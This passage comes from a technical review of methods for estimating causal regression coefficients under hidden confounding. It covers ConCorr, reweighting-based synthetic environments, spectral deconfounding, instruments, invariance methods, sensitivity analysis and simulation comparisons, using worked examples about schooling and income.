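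Their earlier method therefore has to fit two numbers, ζ and the amount of variation in X that the hidden cause explains. It smooths the observed pattern of shares wᵢ and the pattern expected for each pair of values, then compares them. Liu and Chan (2018), in *Confounder Detection in High Dimensional Linear Models using First Moments of Spectral Measures*, object that nothing justifies the choice of smoothing, and that searching over two parameters makes errors hard to control. They instead compare the average of the eigenvalues weighted by wᵢ with the plain average. In the example with ten pairs, the weighted average is 0.53 and the plain one is 1. A large difference in either direction suggests confounding, so the test also covers the opposite tilt. It still needs a threshold, and it doesn't determine how large a penalty to use.

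A more worrying failure occurs when β itself has a special orientation. Test scores tend to be positively correlated, and each of them may well raise income. The causal vector then leans towards the sums, where X varies most, and the method underestimates the confounding. If β in the example lies entirely along the sums, with the same length as before, the estimate of ζ falls from 0.74 to 0.40, although the true value is still 0.74. Janzing and Schölkopf suspected that this was why their method underestimated a known confounder in an experiment with a light sensor, and they expect the problem to be common.

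Another difficulty is that ζ depends on the predictors' units, even when the underlying causal relationships are the same. Suppose one coefficient has a causal part of 1 and no confounding, and another has a confounding part of 1 and no causal effect, so that ζ = 0.5. If the first predictor is schooling and the analyst records it in months instead of years, its coefficient becomes 1/12 and ζ rises to 0.99.

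Rescaling every predictor to variance 1 makes the answer independent of the units, but it also changes the covariance matrix and β together, and the method is expected to work because the two are chosen independently. Janzing notes that rescaling uncorrelated predictors would ruin the method entirely, because every direction would then have the same variance and the coefficients could not favour directions with higher or lower variance. The 2017 paper reports that rescaling made little difference to average performance in simulations, though individual estimates sometimes changed considerably. Janzing and Schölkopf recommend avoiding rescaling if possible and being sceptical of the results otherwise.

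### How strong the penalty should be

Janzing suggested that causal models often need a stronger penalty than predictive ones. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the causal penalty is always the larger of the two. Vankadara and colleagues answered this for ridge regression in a linear model with uncorrelated predictors of variance 1, and their answer depends on the sign of the confounding strength. They define it as

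ζ = (Γ · β̃) / ‖β̃‖²,

where Γ · β̃ is the sum of the products of corresponding coefficients. If β and Γ are perpendicular, this equals the earlier definition. Otherwise it can be negative or greater than 1.

With unlimited data the result has a short derivation. By this definition, the part of β that lies along β̃ is (1 − ζ)β̃. Ridge regression multiplies β̃ by 1/(1 + λ). It comes closest to β when 1/(1 + λ) = 1 − ζ, which gives

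λ = ζ/(1 − ζ).

| Confounding strength ζ | Best multiplier for β̃ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 or more | 0 | infinite |

For ζ = 0.5 the formula gives λ = 1, which halves the coefficients. In the earlier example with one predictor where X and Z contribute equally, the regression slope is 1 and the causal coefficient is 0.5, so halving gives the causal coefficient exactly. With many predictors, halving is the best ridge can do, but it may not recover β. For example, if β and Γ are perpendicular and equally long, the squared distance between the halved vector and β is half of β's squared length.

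When ζ is negative, the hidden causes work against the causal effect and make the coefficients too small, so any penalty does harm, at least with unlimited data. Once ζ exceeds 0.5, ordinary regression does worse under intervention than predicting the average for everyone. When ζ is 1 or more, the regression coefficients are perpendicular to the causal ones or point away from them, so it is better to ignore X.

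With limited data, the best penalty for prediction is above zero, but the causal penalty is still larger than the predictive one if and only if ζ is positive. Suppose there are 300 records and 30 predictors, which together explain half the variance of Y. The formulas of Vankadara and colleagues, which are exact in the limit of many predictors and records, then give a best λ for prediction of 0.1. The best λ for intervention is about 1.17 when ζ = 0.5, and zero or negative when ζ is below about −0.12. In prediction, a stronger penalty reduces noise but always increases systematic error, whereas in estimating the effects of interventions under confounding it can reduce both.

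The independent mechanisms assumption makes β and Γ nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so it rules out negative values of ζ. Janzing's conjecture is therefore correct under that assumption, except when there is no confounding, where the two penalties are equal. But someone has reason to reject the assumption if they know that a hidden cause works against the effect, for instance because a charity gives extra tuition to the pupils with the worst prospects.

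There is also an awkward gap between this theory and the estimator. If the predictors are uncorrelated with equal variances v, the function that the estimator minimizes becomes

log(v + θ) + log(v/(v + θ)) = log v,

whatever the value of θ. The data then contain no information about ζ. So the simple formula for λ holds in exactly the case where the analyst cannot estimate the number that goes into it from one distribution.

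### Estimating confounding strength from a sample

When X does vary more in some directions than in others, Rendsburg and colleagues prove that the estimator approaches the right ζ as the number of predictors grows, if the analyst knows the covariance matrix of X and the regression coefficients exactly. The estimator generally fails to do so when these are estimated from a sample. The method needs many predictors so that random variation averages out, but each additional predictor makes the covariance matrix harder to estimate. If the number of records grows only in proportion to the number of predictors, the estimation errors never disappear.

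The estimator uses τ, the average of 1/vᵢ, and computing τ from a sample inflates it by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n), where d is the number of predictors and n the number of records. With 100 predictors and 400 records, the factor is 4/3. The estimate of θ is wrong in general too, because overfitting also tilts the sample's coefficients. It would converge to the right value only if the ratio of hidden sources to predictors satisfied a particular equation, which there is no reason to expect.

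Rendsburg and colleagues correct both parts. They multiply the sample value of τ by 1 − d/n. For θ, they use results from random matrix theory, which describes how the eigenvalues of a large sample covariance matrix differ from the true ones. They use the sample eigenvalues, the fitted coefficients and the residual variance to estimate the slope of the function that the analyst would minimize with perfect knowledge, then look for the θ where this slope is zero. The corrected estimate converges to the true ζ if there are more records than predictors and the eigenvalues are not all the same. They have no guarantee for a finite sample.

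The correction makes ζ estimable but leaves the individual coefficients in β unidentified. As Rendsburg and colleagues stress, independent mechanisms identify only single numbers that average over many directions, such as ζ. An economist therefore cannot learn the effect of schooling from a perfect estimate of ζ, even with an infinite survey.

### A bound on the interventional error

Janzing's other argument for simple models does not require estimating anything. Statistical learning theory bounds the error on new data by the training error plus a term that grows with the richness of the class of candidate functions. Janzing derives a similar bound on the interventional error in terms of the observational error.

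He assumes ℓ uncorrelated hidden causes Z, each with variance 1, which may affect X in any way, linear or not. They add αZ to Y, where α has a random direction and αZ has variance V. Let g(X) be the mean of the rest of Y given X, and f(X) a candidate predictor. The interventional error of f exceeds its observational error by

2 × the covariance of f(X) − g(X) with αZ.

In the earlier example with one predictor, this is 2α(b − β) for slope b. With α = β = 0.5 and b = 1, it equals 0.5, the difference between the errors of 1.5 and 1 in the table.

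Each candidate function has a list of ℓ covariances with the hidden causes, which is a vector in ℓ dimensions. Janzing calls the number of dimensions that these vectors span the correlation dimension, D. For linear functions of four predictors, D is at most 4. If D is much smaller than ℓ, a random α will be nearly perpendicular to all of these vectors, so the extra error will be small for every function in the class at once. Specifically, if the standard deviation of f(X) − g(X) is at most B, then for any κ > 1,

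interventional error ≤ observational error + 2B√(Vκ(D + 1)/ℓ)

with probability at least

1 − exp[(D + 1)(1 − κ + ln κ)/2].

This differs from the printed versions in three details. Both omit the factor of 2, because the derivation drops it when expanding a square. The preprint gives the exponential itself as the probability that the bound holds, which would make a looser bound less likely to hold. The published version corrects this, but its exponent contains an undefined n, which the lemma used in the proof implies should be D + 1.

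With 500 hidden causes, D = 4, V = B = 1 and κ = 4, the extra error is at most 0.4 with probability about 98%. Nobody can observe ℓ, D or B in practice, so Janzing expects the result to offer qualitative insight more than usable numbers. It supports choosing from a narrow class of functions when the hidden influences are many and complicated, because functions in such a class cannot reproduce most of their effect on Y, which is left as noise.

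The bound is uninformative when κ(D + 1) is at least ℓ, because the extra error can never exceed 2B√V. This rules out using it for a single strong hidden cause, such as parents' status, or for unrestricted linear regression when X = Z, where D = ℓ. The reviewer who doubted that the model contained confounding found the case X = Z paradoxical, because measuring X also measures every hidden cause. But, as in the example with one predictor, we cannot tell from the data whether X or Z affects Y.

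## One distribution: other assumptions that can replace environments

Janzing's ConCorr assumes that hidden causes push the coefficients in random directions, and even then it doesn't identify β. Some other methods that start from a single observational distribution make assumptions about the noise or about how many predictors a hidden cause affects. Others require an additional recorded variable or data from a related task.

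### Environments made by reweighting

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, make environments by reweighting one dataset. They assume that

Y = g₀(X) + ε,

where g₀ is the causal predictor and the noise ε is independent of the prediction g₀(X). The mean squared error of g₀ is then the same among people with low, middling and high predictions. An analyst can give some of these groups more weight than others, and the average error of g₀ will not change. For most other predictors it will.

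In an invented example, schooling is normal with variance 1, and

- income = schooling + luck, where luck is 1 or −1 with equal probability
- house value = income + η, where η is 2 or −2 with equal probability

The best linear predictor of income is 0.8 × schooling + 0.2 × house value. Its mean squared error is 0.80 overall, but 0.85 for people with an average predicted income and 0.56 for people whose prediction is 3 units from the average, so putting more weight on extreme predictions lowers its error. Predicting from schooling alone gives an error of 1 at every prediction, so this kind of reweighting doesn't change its error.

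There are infinitely many ways to reweight, but Yang and colleagues prove that it is enough to look at the people whose prediction is at most s, for every threshold s. If the squared error is constant, a group with 30% of the people accounts for 30% of the total squared error. Their penalty, T(g), averages the squared gap between these two shares over all thresholds, then multiplies by the square of the overall mean squared error. The method minimizes

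mean squared error of g + λT(g).

With λ = 0, this is ordinary regression. With a very large λ, only predictors with constant squared error remain, and the method picks the most accurate of them, which in the example is schooling. House value alone also has constant squared error, but its error is higher, at 4.

### The orthogonality condition

If η is instead 0.5 or −0.5, house value alone has an error of 0.25 at every prediction, compared with 1 for schooling, so the method no longer picks schooling, however large λ is.

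Yang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming orthogonality, which means that no predictor with constant squared error may correlate with ε. Expanding the square shows why this is enough:

error of g = Var(ε) + E[(g(X) − g₀(X))²] − 2E[g(X)ε].

If the last term is zero, any departure from g₀ raises the error, so g₀ is the most accurate predictor left. House value contains luck, which is ε here, so its last term is −2, which more than offsets the 1.25 that differing from g₀ adds to its error. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the method still finds schooling when η is 2 or −2, even though house value violates the condition there too.

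Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can't be tested with a single distribution. They provide a test of whether a given predictor has constant squared error, but a predictor can pass it without being causal.

The method can handle some hidden confounding. If family wealth raises income and house value but not schooling, ε remains independent of g₀(X), although a predictor that uses house value might then violate orthogonality. If parents' status raises both schooling and income, the first assumption fails, so the method can't correct the slope of 4 in the original schooling example.

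### Normal data and the choice of λ

The method also fails when X and Y are jointly normal. The residual of the least-squares fit is then independent of X, so its average squared error doesn't vary with X and its penalty is zero. No predictor has a lower error, so the method returns the least-squares fit for every λ. In the first house-value environment, with normal noise, that fit is 0.2 × schooling + 0.8 × house value, although only schooling is a cause. The method can still work when the noise in Y is normal, but only if some other part of the system is not.

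Even when g₀ can't be recovered, the penalty offers some protection. Yang and colleagues prove that the penalised error equals the worst error over all reweightings of the data based on the prediction, minus a term that grows with the strength of the reweighting. For large λ, the penalised error may only be an upper bound, because the exact formula allows negative weights. But reweighting never changes the distribution of Y given X, so this guarantee doesn't cover a country where higher earners live in cheaper houses.

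Choosing λ remains a problem. The theory bounds the squared distance to g₀ by terms of order 1/λ, 1/√n and λ/n, which suggests that λ should grow like √n, but it doesn't determine the constant that multiplies √n. With 10,000 records, √n is 100, but λ = 10 and λ = 1,000 also fit the theory. A small λ leaves the fit close to ordinary regression, and a very large one can favor the wrong predictor, because in a sample even g₀ has a penalty slightly above zero and another predictor may have a smaller one by chance.

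Cross-validation doesn't resolve the choice of λ. With enough data, the held-out squared error is lowest at λ = 0 and the held-out penalty is lowest at the largest λ considered, much as happened with the convex risk difference and two environments. Yang and colleagues leave open how to choose λ from the data.

The method also extends to several environments, with the penalty computed within each one. Differences between the environments then replace orthogonality, and the method can work even with normally distributed data.

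### Noise that is not normal

When η = ±0.5, predicting from house value gives a constant squared error, but the error is not independent of house value. The error equals −η, and people in expensive houses tend to have a positive η. A test of full independence would therefore reject house value and keep schooling.

Additive-noise models rely on this kind of independence, assuming that each variable is a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of them. Rendsburg and colleagues note that such assumptions reduce the number of causal models that can explain a given distribution. In linear models, the noise must also be non-normal. With normal noise, least squares produces a residual that is independent of the predictors whether or not they are causes, because uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent.

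A hidden common cause makes matters harder, but linear models with non-normal noise still carry some information. In the original schooling example, substituting the equation for education into the one for income gives

- education = status + other influences
- income = 6 × status + 2 × other influences + luck

Suppose status and the other influences are usually near their averages and occasionally extreme. In a plot of income against education, people with extreme status then lie along a line of slope 6, and people with extreme values of the other influences lie along a line of slope 2. With enough data an analyst can find both lines, but can't tell which one belongs to the hidden confounder. If the true causal effect were 6, and the other influences were a hidden cause that lowers income by 4, the data would be exactly the same. Non-normality therefore narrows β to two candidates, 2 and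 6. Someone who is sure the confounder raises income can discard 6.

Rendsburg and colleagues cite a 2008 method by Hoyer, Shimizu and colleagues that uses this structure to find causal directions despite hidden variables. They also cite later work on non-linear models. All these methods depend on the assumed form of the equations. The closer the noise is to normal, the more data it takes to see the lines.

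### Hidden causes that touch many predictors

In genetics, ancestry can affect the measured activity of thousands of genes as well as the disease under study. In *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018) assume that each hidden cause affects many predictors in this way (dense confounding), while only a few predictors affect Y.

Suppose there are 99 predictors, each the sum of the same hidden cause and its own independent noise. The hidden cause and each noise term have variance 1. The hidden cause also adds its own value to Y. Regression then overestimates each coefficient by 0.01. Together, these small errors reproduce 99% of the variance of the hidden cause's effect on Y, because all the predictors rise and fall with the hidden cause.

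These errors lie along the predictors' common average, the direction in which the predictors vary most. The variance is 100 in that direction and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. Ćevid and colleagues propose the Trim transform, which caps the spread of the data in each direction at the median spread and leaves the directions unchanged. In the example, it reduces the variance contributed by the confounding from 0.99 to 0.01, and the variance contributed by a predictor with a true coefficient of 1 from 2 to 1. The lasso, applied to the transformed data, can then drop the small confounded coefficients and keep the large causal ones.

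The Trim transform does not require guessing the number of hidden causes, unlike the older practice in genetics of removing the top few principal components entirely.

Ćevid and colleagues prove that, with more predictors than records, the coefficient error shrinks at the same rate as the lasso's does without confounding. If the number of predictors p is fixed, though, an error of order √(s/p) remains however many records there are, where s is the number of predictors with a real effect. Identification therefore comes from measuring more predictors. The method fails if a hidden cause affects only one predictor, which in the example would add 0.5 to that predictor's coefficient. It also fails if all 99 predictors raise Y a little, because it will treat their joint effect as confounding.

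This correction is the opposite of Janzing's, which shrinks the directions where X varies least. Dense confounding is worst in the directions where X varies most. Choosing between the two corrections requires some idea of how the hidden causes work, because the wrong one shrinks the causal part and keeps the confounding.

### Cross-validation with a model of the confounding

Ćevid and colleagues warn that cross-validation tends to choose a lasso penalty that is too small, and suggest using a slightly larger one.

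In *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026) encounter the same problem with gradient boosting, which builds a predictor in many small steps, each correcting the remaining errors. Their version slows learning in the high-variance directions. Suppose each step normally learns 10% of what remains, but only 0.1% in the confounded direction. After 50 steps the model has learned 99.5% of the signal and 5% of the confounding. After 5,000 steps it has learned more than 99% of both. The transformation therefore limits confounding only if the analyst also stops early, which acts as a penalty.

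Plain cross-validation would stop boosting too late, because the training and held-out folds share the confounding. Nava and colleagues instead predict the held-out fold with the boosted predictor plus a separate component that represents the confounding. This component has many small random coefficients, and they estimate its size from the data. The score then improves little if the boosted predictor also fits the confounding. This gives an analyst with one distribution a usable tuning rule, but the rule is only as good as the model of the confounding. If real effects were also spread across many small coefficients, the component would absorb them as confounding.

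Spectral deconfounding seems to do little harm when there is no confounding. *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (2025), which applies the idea to averages of decision trees, reports that its method and ordinary random forests perform similarly in that case.

### Instruments and anchors

Sometimes a dataset from one setting includes a variable that affects X but is unrelated to the hidden causes. Suppose a scholarship lottery gives some people more education. Lottery wins are independent of status and luck, so their covariance with income is 2 times their covariance with education. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives β = 2, even though status is hidden.

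This works only if the lottery affects income through education alone. Suppose winning adds half a year of schooling but also gives access to an alumni network worth $1,000 a year. The estimate becomes 2 + 1/0.5 = 4, the same as the confounded slope. If winning added only a tenth of a year, the estimate would be 2 + 1/0.1 = 12. With one instrument and one predictor, this problem can't be detected from the data. Anchor regression can still protect predictions here.

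### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions within some distance ρ of the observed one, without identifying causes.

With one predictor, suppose an adversary may move people's X values by up to ρ in root mean square. The worst root mean squared error of slope b is then

√E[(Y − bX)²] + ρ|b|,

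because the adversary does most damage by moving each X so as to enlarge the existing error. So the method shrinks the slope, as ridge and lasso do, with ρ as the penalty.

In the three worlds where X = Z and the regression slope is 1, a distance of 0.45 halves the slope and a distance of 0.71 or more sets it to zero, regardless of the causal effect.

The distance is also hard to choose. Yang and colleagues point out that a ball large enough to contain the relevant shifts may also include impossible ones, while a smaller ball may leave out relevant ones. A related approach guards against the worst of several known groups, but it requires someone to supply the groups.

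### Splitting a dataset on a recorded variable

Records often include a date, a location or other collection details. Invariant causal prediction can use such a variable to split a dataset, as with distance to college, but the analyst has to choose the split. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses an algorithm to find it. The algorithm looks for the grouping on the recorded variable in which one shared predictor loses the most accuracy compared with separate predictors for each group. It then searches for features with which the shared predictor loses no accuracy even under this grouping.

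They prove that the method finds the invariant features under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

1. Once the invariant features are known, the recorded variable tells us nothing more about Y.
2. For every other feature, some grouping on the recorded variable changes its relation to Y.

Both conditions are also necessary for the method. If condition 1 fails, the method discards invariant features. A direct cause of Y that is missing from the features violates this condition, and so does an effect of Y. For example, in classifying land cover from satellite data, location is a better choice than climate, because climate partly determines what grows in a place.

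If condition 2 fails, the method keeps features it should reject. In the earlier example, the slope was 0.5 in one town and 1.5 in the other. Splitting the pooled survey by birth month instead would give a slope of 1 in all twelve groups, so the slope would look stable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if the environments don't shift the unstable features in distinguishable ways, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In one of their models, the sample size needed falls with the square of the difference between environments, so a few very different groups can be more useful than many similar ones.

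Another approach adds the recorded variable to the causal diagram, where its arrows show which mechanisms change. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that this also requires background assumptions, such as that nothing else in the system influences the recorded variable.

### Inferring the groups

If nobody recorded such a variable, it is tempting to have an algorithm infer the groups from X and Y alone. Lin and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features, whose errors are independent. The data come from two equally large groups, and the table gives the share of records in which each feature matches the label:

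| | Feature 1, group 1 | Feature 1, group 2 | Feature 2, group 1 | Feature 2, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| World B | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Feature 1 is invariant in world A, and feature 2 is invariant in world B. An analyst who knows the groups can see this. With the groups pooled, both worlds have the same joint distribution, in which feature 1 matches the label 75% of the time and feature 2 matches it 85% of the time. An algorithm that sees only this distribution must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for every joint distribution in which the unstable features carry information about the label, some other process produces the same data with different invariant features.

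Some algorithms for inferring groups perform well, which means they rely on an additional assumption. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes EIIL, which trains an ordinary model and then divides the records so that this model violates invariance as much as possible. If the model relies entirely on feature 2, the division separates records where feature 2 matches the label from those where it doesn't. Feature 1 matches the label 75% of the time in both groups, so it looks invariant.

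That is correct in world A and wrong in world B. EIIL works if the first model relies on the unstable feature. Ordinary training usually favours the feature that predicts better, so EIIL implicitly assumes that this is the unstable one. The assumption holds in the house-value example and in many benchmarks built to show the problem, but nothing in the data guarantees it.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves that the same difficulty arises with graph data, such as molecules. It adds that the kind of side information Lin and colleagues require is often unavailable for such data, and that the conditions this information must meet cannot be verified without more assumptions.

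*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that recommend products to users whose preferences shift with unrecorded circumstances. Two models can fit the same behaviour equally well at every sample size, yet divide it differently into stable and shifting preferences. Wang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the distribution of the hidden circumstances depends on recorded facts about each user, and that the circumstances affect preferences through a polynomial function. Their proof requires both assumptions to be correct and the recorded facts to vary enough.

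### Borrowing environments from an easier task

Data from several environments may be available but too expensive to label in detail. Telling 300 species of birds and reptiles apart takes an expert, but almost anyone can tell a bird from a reptile. *Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2022) assumes that photographs from one place have species labels and photographs from several places have only the coarse label, bird or reptile. The method looks for features whose relation to the coarse label is the same in every place, then uses those features to learn to classify species from the photographs with species labels.

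This requires that any set of features that includes an unstable one also has an unstable relation to the coarse label. The requirement can fail. If two species of gull happen to live on different coasts in the labelled place, the coastline helps to tell them apart there. But the coastline may be unrelated to whether an animal is a bird, so the coarse labels would not reveal that it is an unstable feature.

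The coarse labels also help choose the penalty on instability. Toyota and Fukumizu split the data from every place into folds, fit on all folds but one, and measure the worst error across places on the held-out fold. They use the worst error because an average doesn't estimate the error in the hardest environment. But in most places they can only measure the error on the coarse label, which is smaller than the error on the species.

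They correct for this by splitting the loss in two. With logarithmic loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer), the species loss equals the coarse-label loss plus the loss from telling species apart within each coarse class. They estimate the second part from the fully labelled place and add it to the coarse-label loss everywhere else.

Both versions provably choose the right penalty if some place differs enough from the labelled one. Suppose the invariant predictor has a loss of 0.7. Without the correction, the guarantee requires every predictor that uses unstable features to give the right coarse label a probability below about 0.50 for practically every photograph in at least one place. If 0.5 of such a predictor's loss comes from telling species apart, the correction raises this limit to about 0.82. The condition is still strict, but cross-validation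 here compares real environments, so it can detect a predictor that fails elsewhere.

### How strong would the confounding have to be?

Someone who accepts none of these assumptions can still do a sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The schooling example shows how it works. The regression slope is 4, education has variance 2, and income has a variance of 9 around the regression line. Suppose one hidden cause accounts for at most a share q of the variance of education. It can't account for more than all of the remaining variance in income, so the confounding part of the slope is at most

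√(4.5 × q/(1 − q)),

where 4.5 is 9 divided by 2.

If q is a quarter, this is 1.22, so the causal effect lies between 2.78 and 5.22. If q is a half, the effect lies between 1.88 and 6.12, a range that includes the true value of 2. For the effect to be zero, the hidden cause would have to account for at least 78% of the variance of education. An economist who finds that implausible can conclude that schooling raises income, without knowing by how much.

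Rendsburg and colleagues describe a popular version for studies of treatments, which uses two unknown quantities for the strength of confounding and assumes nothing else about the hidden cause. The E-value combines them into one number, how strongly a hidden cause would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. If treated people are twice as likely to recover, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Each link would then have to multiply the relevant risk by 3.4, or one by more if the other is weaker.

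A large E-value doesn't rule out such a cause. The analyst still has to judge from knowledge of the subject whether one exists, and comparing the required strength with that of the causes they measured can help.

The nine routes compare as follows:

| Route | What it assumes | What it provides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic environments | Noise independent of the causal prediction; orthogonality | The causal predictor | Jointly normal data; an accurate non-causal predictor with constant squared error |
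| Non-normal or additive noise | A known form for the equations | Causal directions; with a hidden cause, perhaps a few candidates for β | Nearly normal noise; wrong form |
| Spectral deconfounding | Hidden causes affect many predictors; few predictors affect Y | β, as the number of predictors grows | A hidden cause of few predictors; many small real effects |
| Instrument | A recorded variable that affects Y only through X | β | A direct effect on Y; a weak effect on X |
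| Distributionally robust fitting | A maximum distance to new distributions | A bound on the error, but not β | Distance too large or too small |
| Split on a recorded variable | The variable adds nothing about Y once the invariant features are known | Invariant features | A split that leaves unstable relations unchanged |
| Inferred groups | Often, that unstable features predict better | Invariant features | Stable features that predict better |
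| Borrowed environments | Instability also shows in the coarse labels | Invariant features for the fine labels | Instability only within a coarse class |
| Sensitivity analysis | A limit on the strength of confounding | A range for the effect | A hidden cause stronger than the limit |

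## Results from simulated data

In a simulation the researcher chooses β, so it is easy to measure an estimate's error. The researcher also chooses how the rest of the data are generated, and most of the simulations here use the model that the tested method assumes. They can show that a method works on finite samples when its assumptions hold, and how cross-validation performs on the same data, but not how often real data meet those assumptions.

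### ConCorr against cross-validation

Janzing tested ConCorr on data with 30 predictors and 30 hidden sources. ConCorr sets a ridge or lasso penalty from an estimate of the confounding strength. In each run, he drew the entries of the mixing matrix from a standard normal distribution. He drew the entries of β and the effects of the hidden sources on Y from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations picked at random between 0 and 1. He added noise to Y with a standard deviation of up to 5. Setting the hidden effects to zero removes the confounding and leaves only overfitting.

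He measures the error of an estimate b by

‖b − β‖² / (‖b − β‖² + ‖β‖²).

The error is 0 for a perfect estimate and 0.5 for ignoring X, and it approaches 1 for very bad estimates. For ordinary regression with unlimited data, it equals the confounding strength ζ. A run counts as a success if its error is at least 0.05 below that of both ordinary regression and ignoring X, and as a failure if its error is at least 0.05 above that of either, so some runs are neither.

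Janzing calls this criterion for success demanding, because someone who doesn't know β can't tell which baseline is better. But it is also lenient, because an estimate with an error of 0.45 can succeed even though its squared distance from β is 82% of β's squared length.

The table gives the share of runs that succeeded or failed. Cross-validation here is the leave-one-out version.

| Data | Method | Ridge successes | Ridge failures | Lasso successes | Lasso failures |
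|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding, 50 records | ConCorr | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| No confounding, 50 records | Cross-validation | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Confounding, 1,000 records | ConCorr | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Confounding, 1,000 records | Cross-validation | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Without confounding, cross-validation and ConCorr do about equally well. Cross-validation does somewhat better with the lasso, while ConCorr fails about half as often as cross-validation with ridge. Both sometimes choose too weak a penalty when the error of ordinary regression is close to 1.

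The gap is large with confounding. With a thousand records and 30 predictors, ordinary regression overfits little, so cross-validation chooses almost no penalty and returns nearly the same coefficients. It rarely beats ordinary regression by 0.05, and it fails whenever the error of ordinary regression is above about 0.55. The failure rate of 0.56 therefore mostly reflects how often the design produced confounding strong enough to push the error above that level. With weaker confounding, cross-validation would fail less often but would be no better at detecting confounding.

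Janzing also had to make the software search longer for the best cross-validation score. By default it stopped early, at a stronger penalty than leave-one-out cross-validation would select, so an analyst who kept the default settings would have accidentally got better causal estimates.

Halving every regression coefficient would have been a useful third baseline. If β and the confounding part are perpendicular, this counts as a success whenever ζ is between about 0.32 and 0.69, and as a failure only when ζ is below about 0.18 or above 0.80. Some of ConCorr's successes may therefore depend little on its estimate of ζ.

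### How the design helps ConCorr

ConCorr infers confounding when the coefficient vector points towards directions in which X varies little, so X must vary much more in some directions than in others. A square mixing matrix with normal entries produces such differences, and with 30 predictors the largest variance of X in any direction is typically more than 10,000 times the smallest. Janzing also tried other numbers of predictors, but he warns against drawing strong conclusions from those results because the estimate of ζ depends so heavily on these variances.

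The hidden effects have mean zero, as the theory requires, and β has no preferred direction. The lasso runs depart from the theory because β is normally distributed, but ConCorr still succeeded in 55% of them. This departure is mild compared with a hidden cause that pushes every predictor and Y in the same direction, which none of the runs include.

Janzing gives no figures for confounded data with few records. He reports that cross-validation with the lasso did about as well as ConCorr, probably because sampling error was so large. Many analysts work with this kind of data.

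ConCorr's estimate of ζ is also least reliable in small samples. With 30 predictors, the bias that Rendsburg and colleagues derived inflates τ by a factor of 1.03 for 1,000 records and 2.5 for 50. The confounded runs with published figures used a sample size large enough that this bias hardly matters.

Rendsburg and colleagues report that their corrected estimator improves on the original in experiments, again with data from the causal model that both estimators assume. The experiments also showed that the artificial noise added to the data by one version of the correction can disturb the search for the best θ when the number of predictors is limited. They therefore derived another version that always returns the same answer for the same data.

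### One cause and one effect of Y

Yang and colleagues tested their synthetic environments, which penalise a predictor if its squared error varies with its prediction, on a system with one cause and one effect of Y:

- Y = 2X1 + noise, where the noise is always close to 2 or −2
- X2 = 0.5Y + noise, where the noise is always close to 1.5 or −1.5

The causal coefficients are 2 for X1 and 0 for X2. Ordinary regression gives about 1.39 and 0.61, because X2 contains information about the noise in Y. After fitting on 2,000 records, they changed the equation for X2 in three ways, but not the equation for Y. The table gives the mean squared error over 20 runs, along with the error from guessing the average of Y for every record, which follows from the variance of Y.

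| Predictor | No change | X2 = −0.5Y + noise | X2 = Y + 3 × noise | X2 = −Y + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
| Penalised fit, λ = 1,000,000 | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Average of Y | 8.01 | 8.01 | 8.01 | 8.01 |

The penalised fit has almost exactly the same error as the causal coefficients in every column. When nothing changes, its error is 40% higher than that of ordinary regression. After each change, ordinary regression does worse than guessing the average.

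The result depends on the two-humped noise, which Yang and colleagues chose deliberately. If the noise were normal with the same variances, the penalty would have no effect, and the errors after the changes would again be between about 9 and 14.

The test changes favour the causal coefficients too. For coefficients b₁ and b₂, the errors in the last two columns average

4.01 + (b₁ − 2)² + 19.31b₂²,

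so any weight on X2 raises the larger of the two above 4.01. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error of any linear predictor across the three changes. If the equation for X2 changed only slightly, some weight on X2 would do better.

### How large to make the penalty

With only two coefficients to search, Yang and colleagues tried every pair on a grid that included the causal pair. In a harder design, they fitted a small neural network. The cause is uniform between −2 and 2, Y is a smooth curve in the cause plus skewed noise with variance 1, and the effect is Y plus more noise of the same kind. The network's only inputs are the sum and the difference of the cause and the effect, so it can't exclude the effect by dropping one input.

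They again trained on 2,000 records and then changed the equation for the effect, twice by reversing its sign and once by tripling its noise. The table shows averages over 50 runs. "Distance" is the root mean squared gap between the fitted function and the causal one in the training distribution. The results in the last two rows follow from the design of the simulation.

| Predictor | Distance | Error, no change | Largest error after a change |
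|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (ordinary fit) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 5.01 |
| λ = 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3.34 |
| λ = 100 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 4.08 |
| λ = 500 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 3.01 |
| λ = 1,000 | 0.48 | 1.17 | 2.97 |
| λ = 5,000 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 2.30 |
| λ = 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 2.64 |
| Average of Y | 0.59 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
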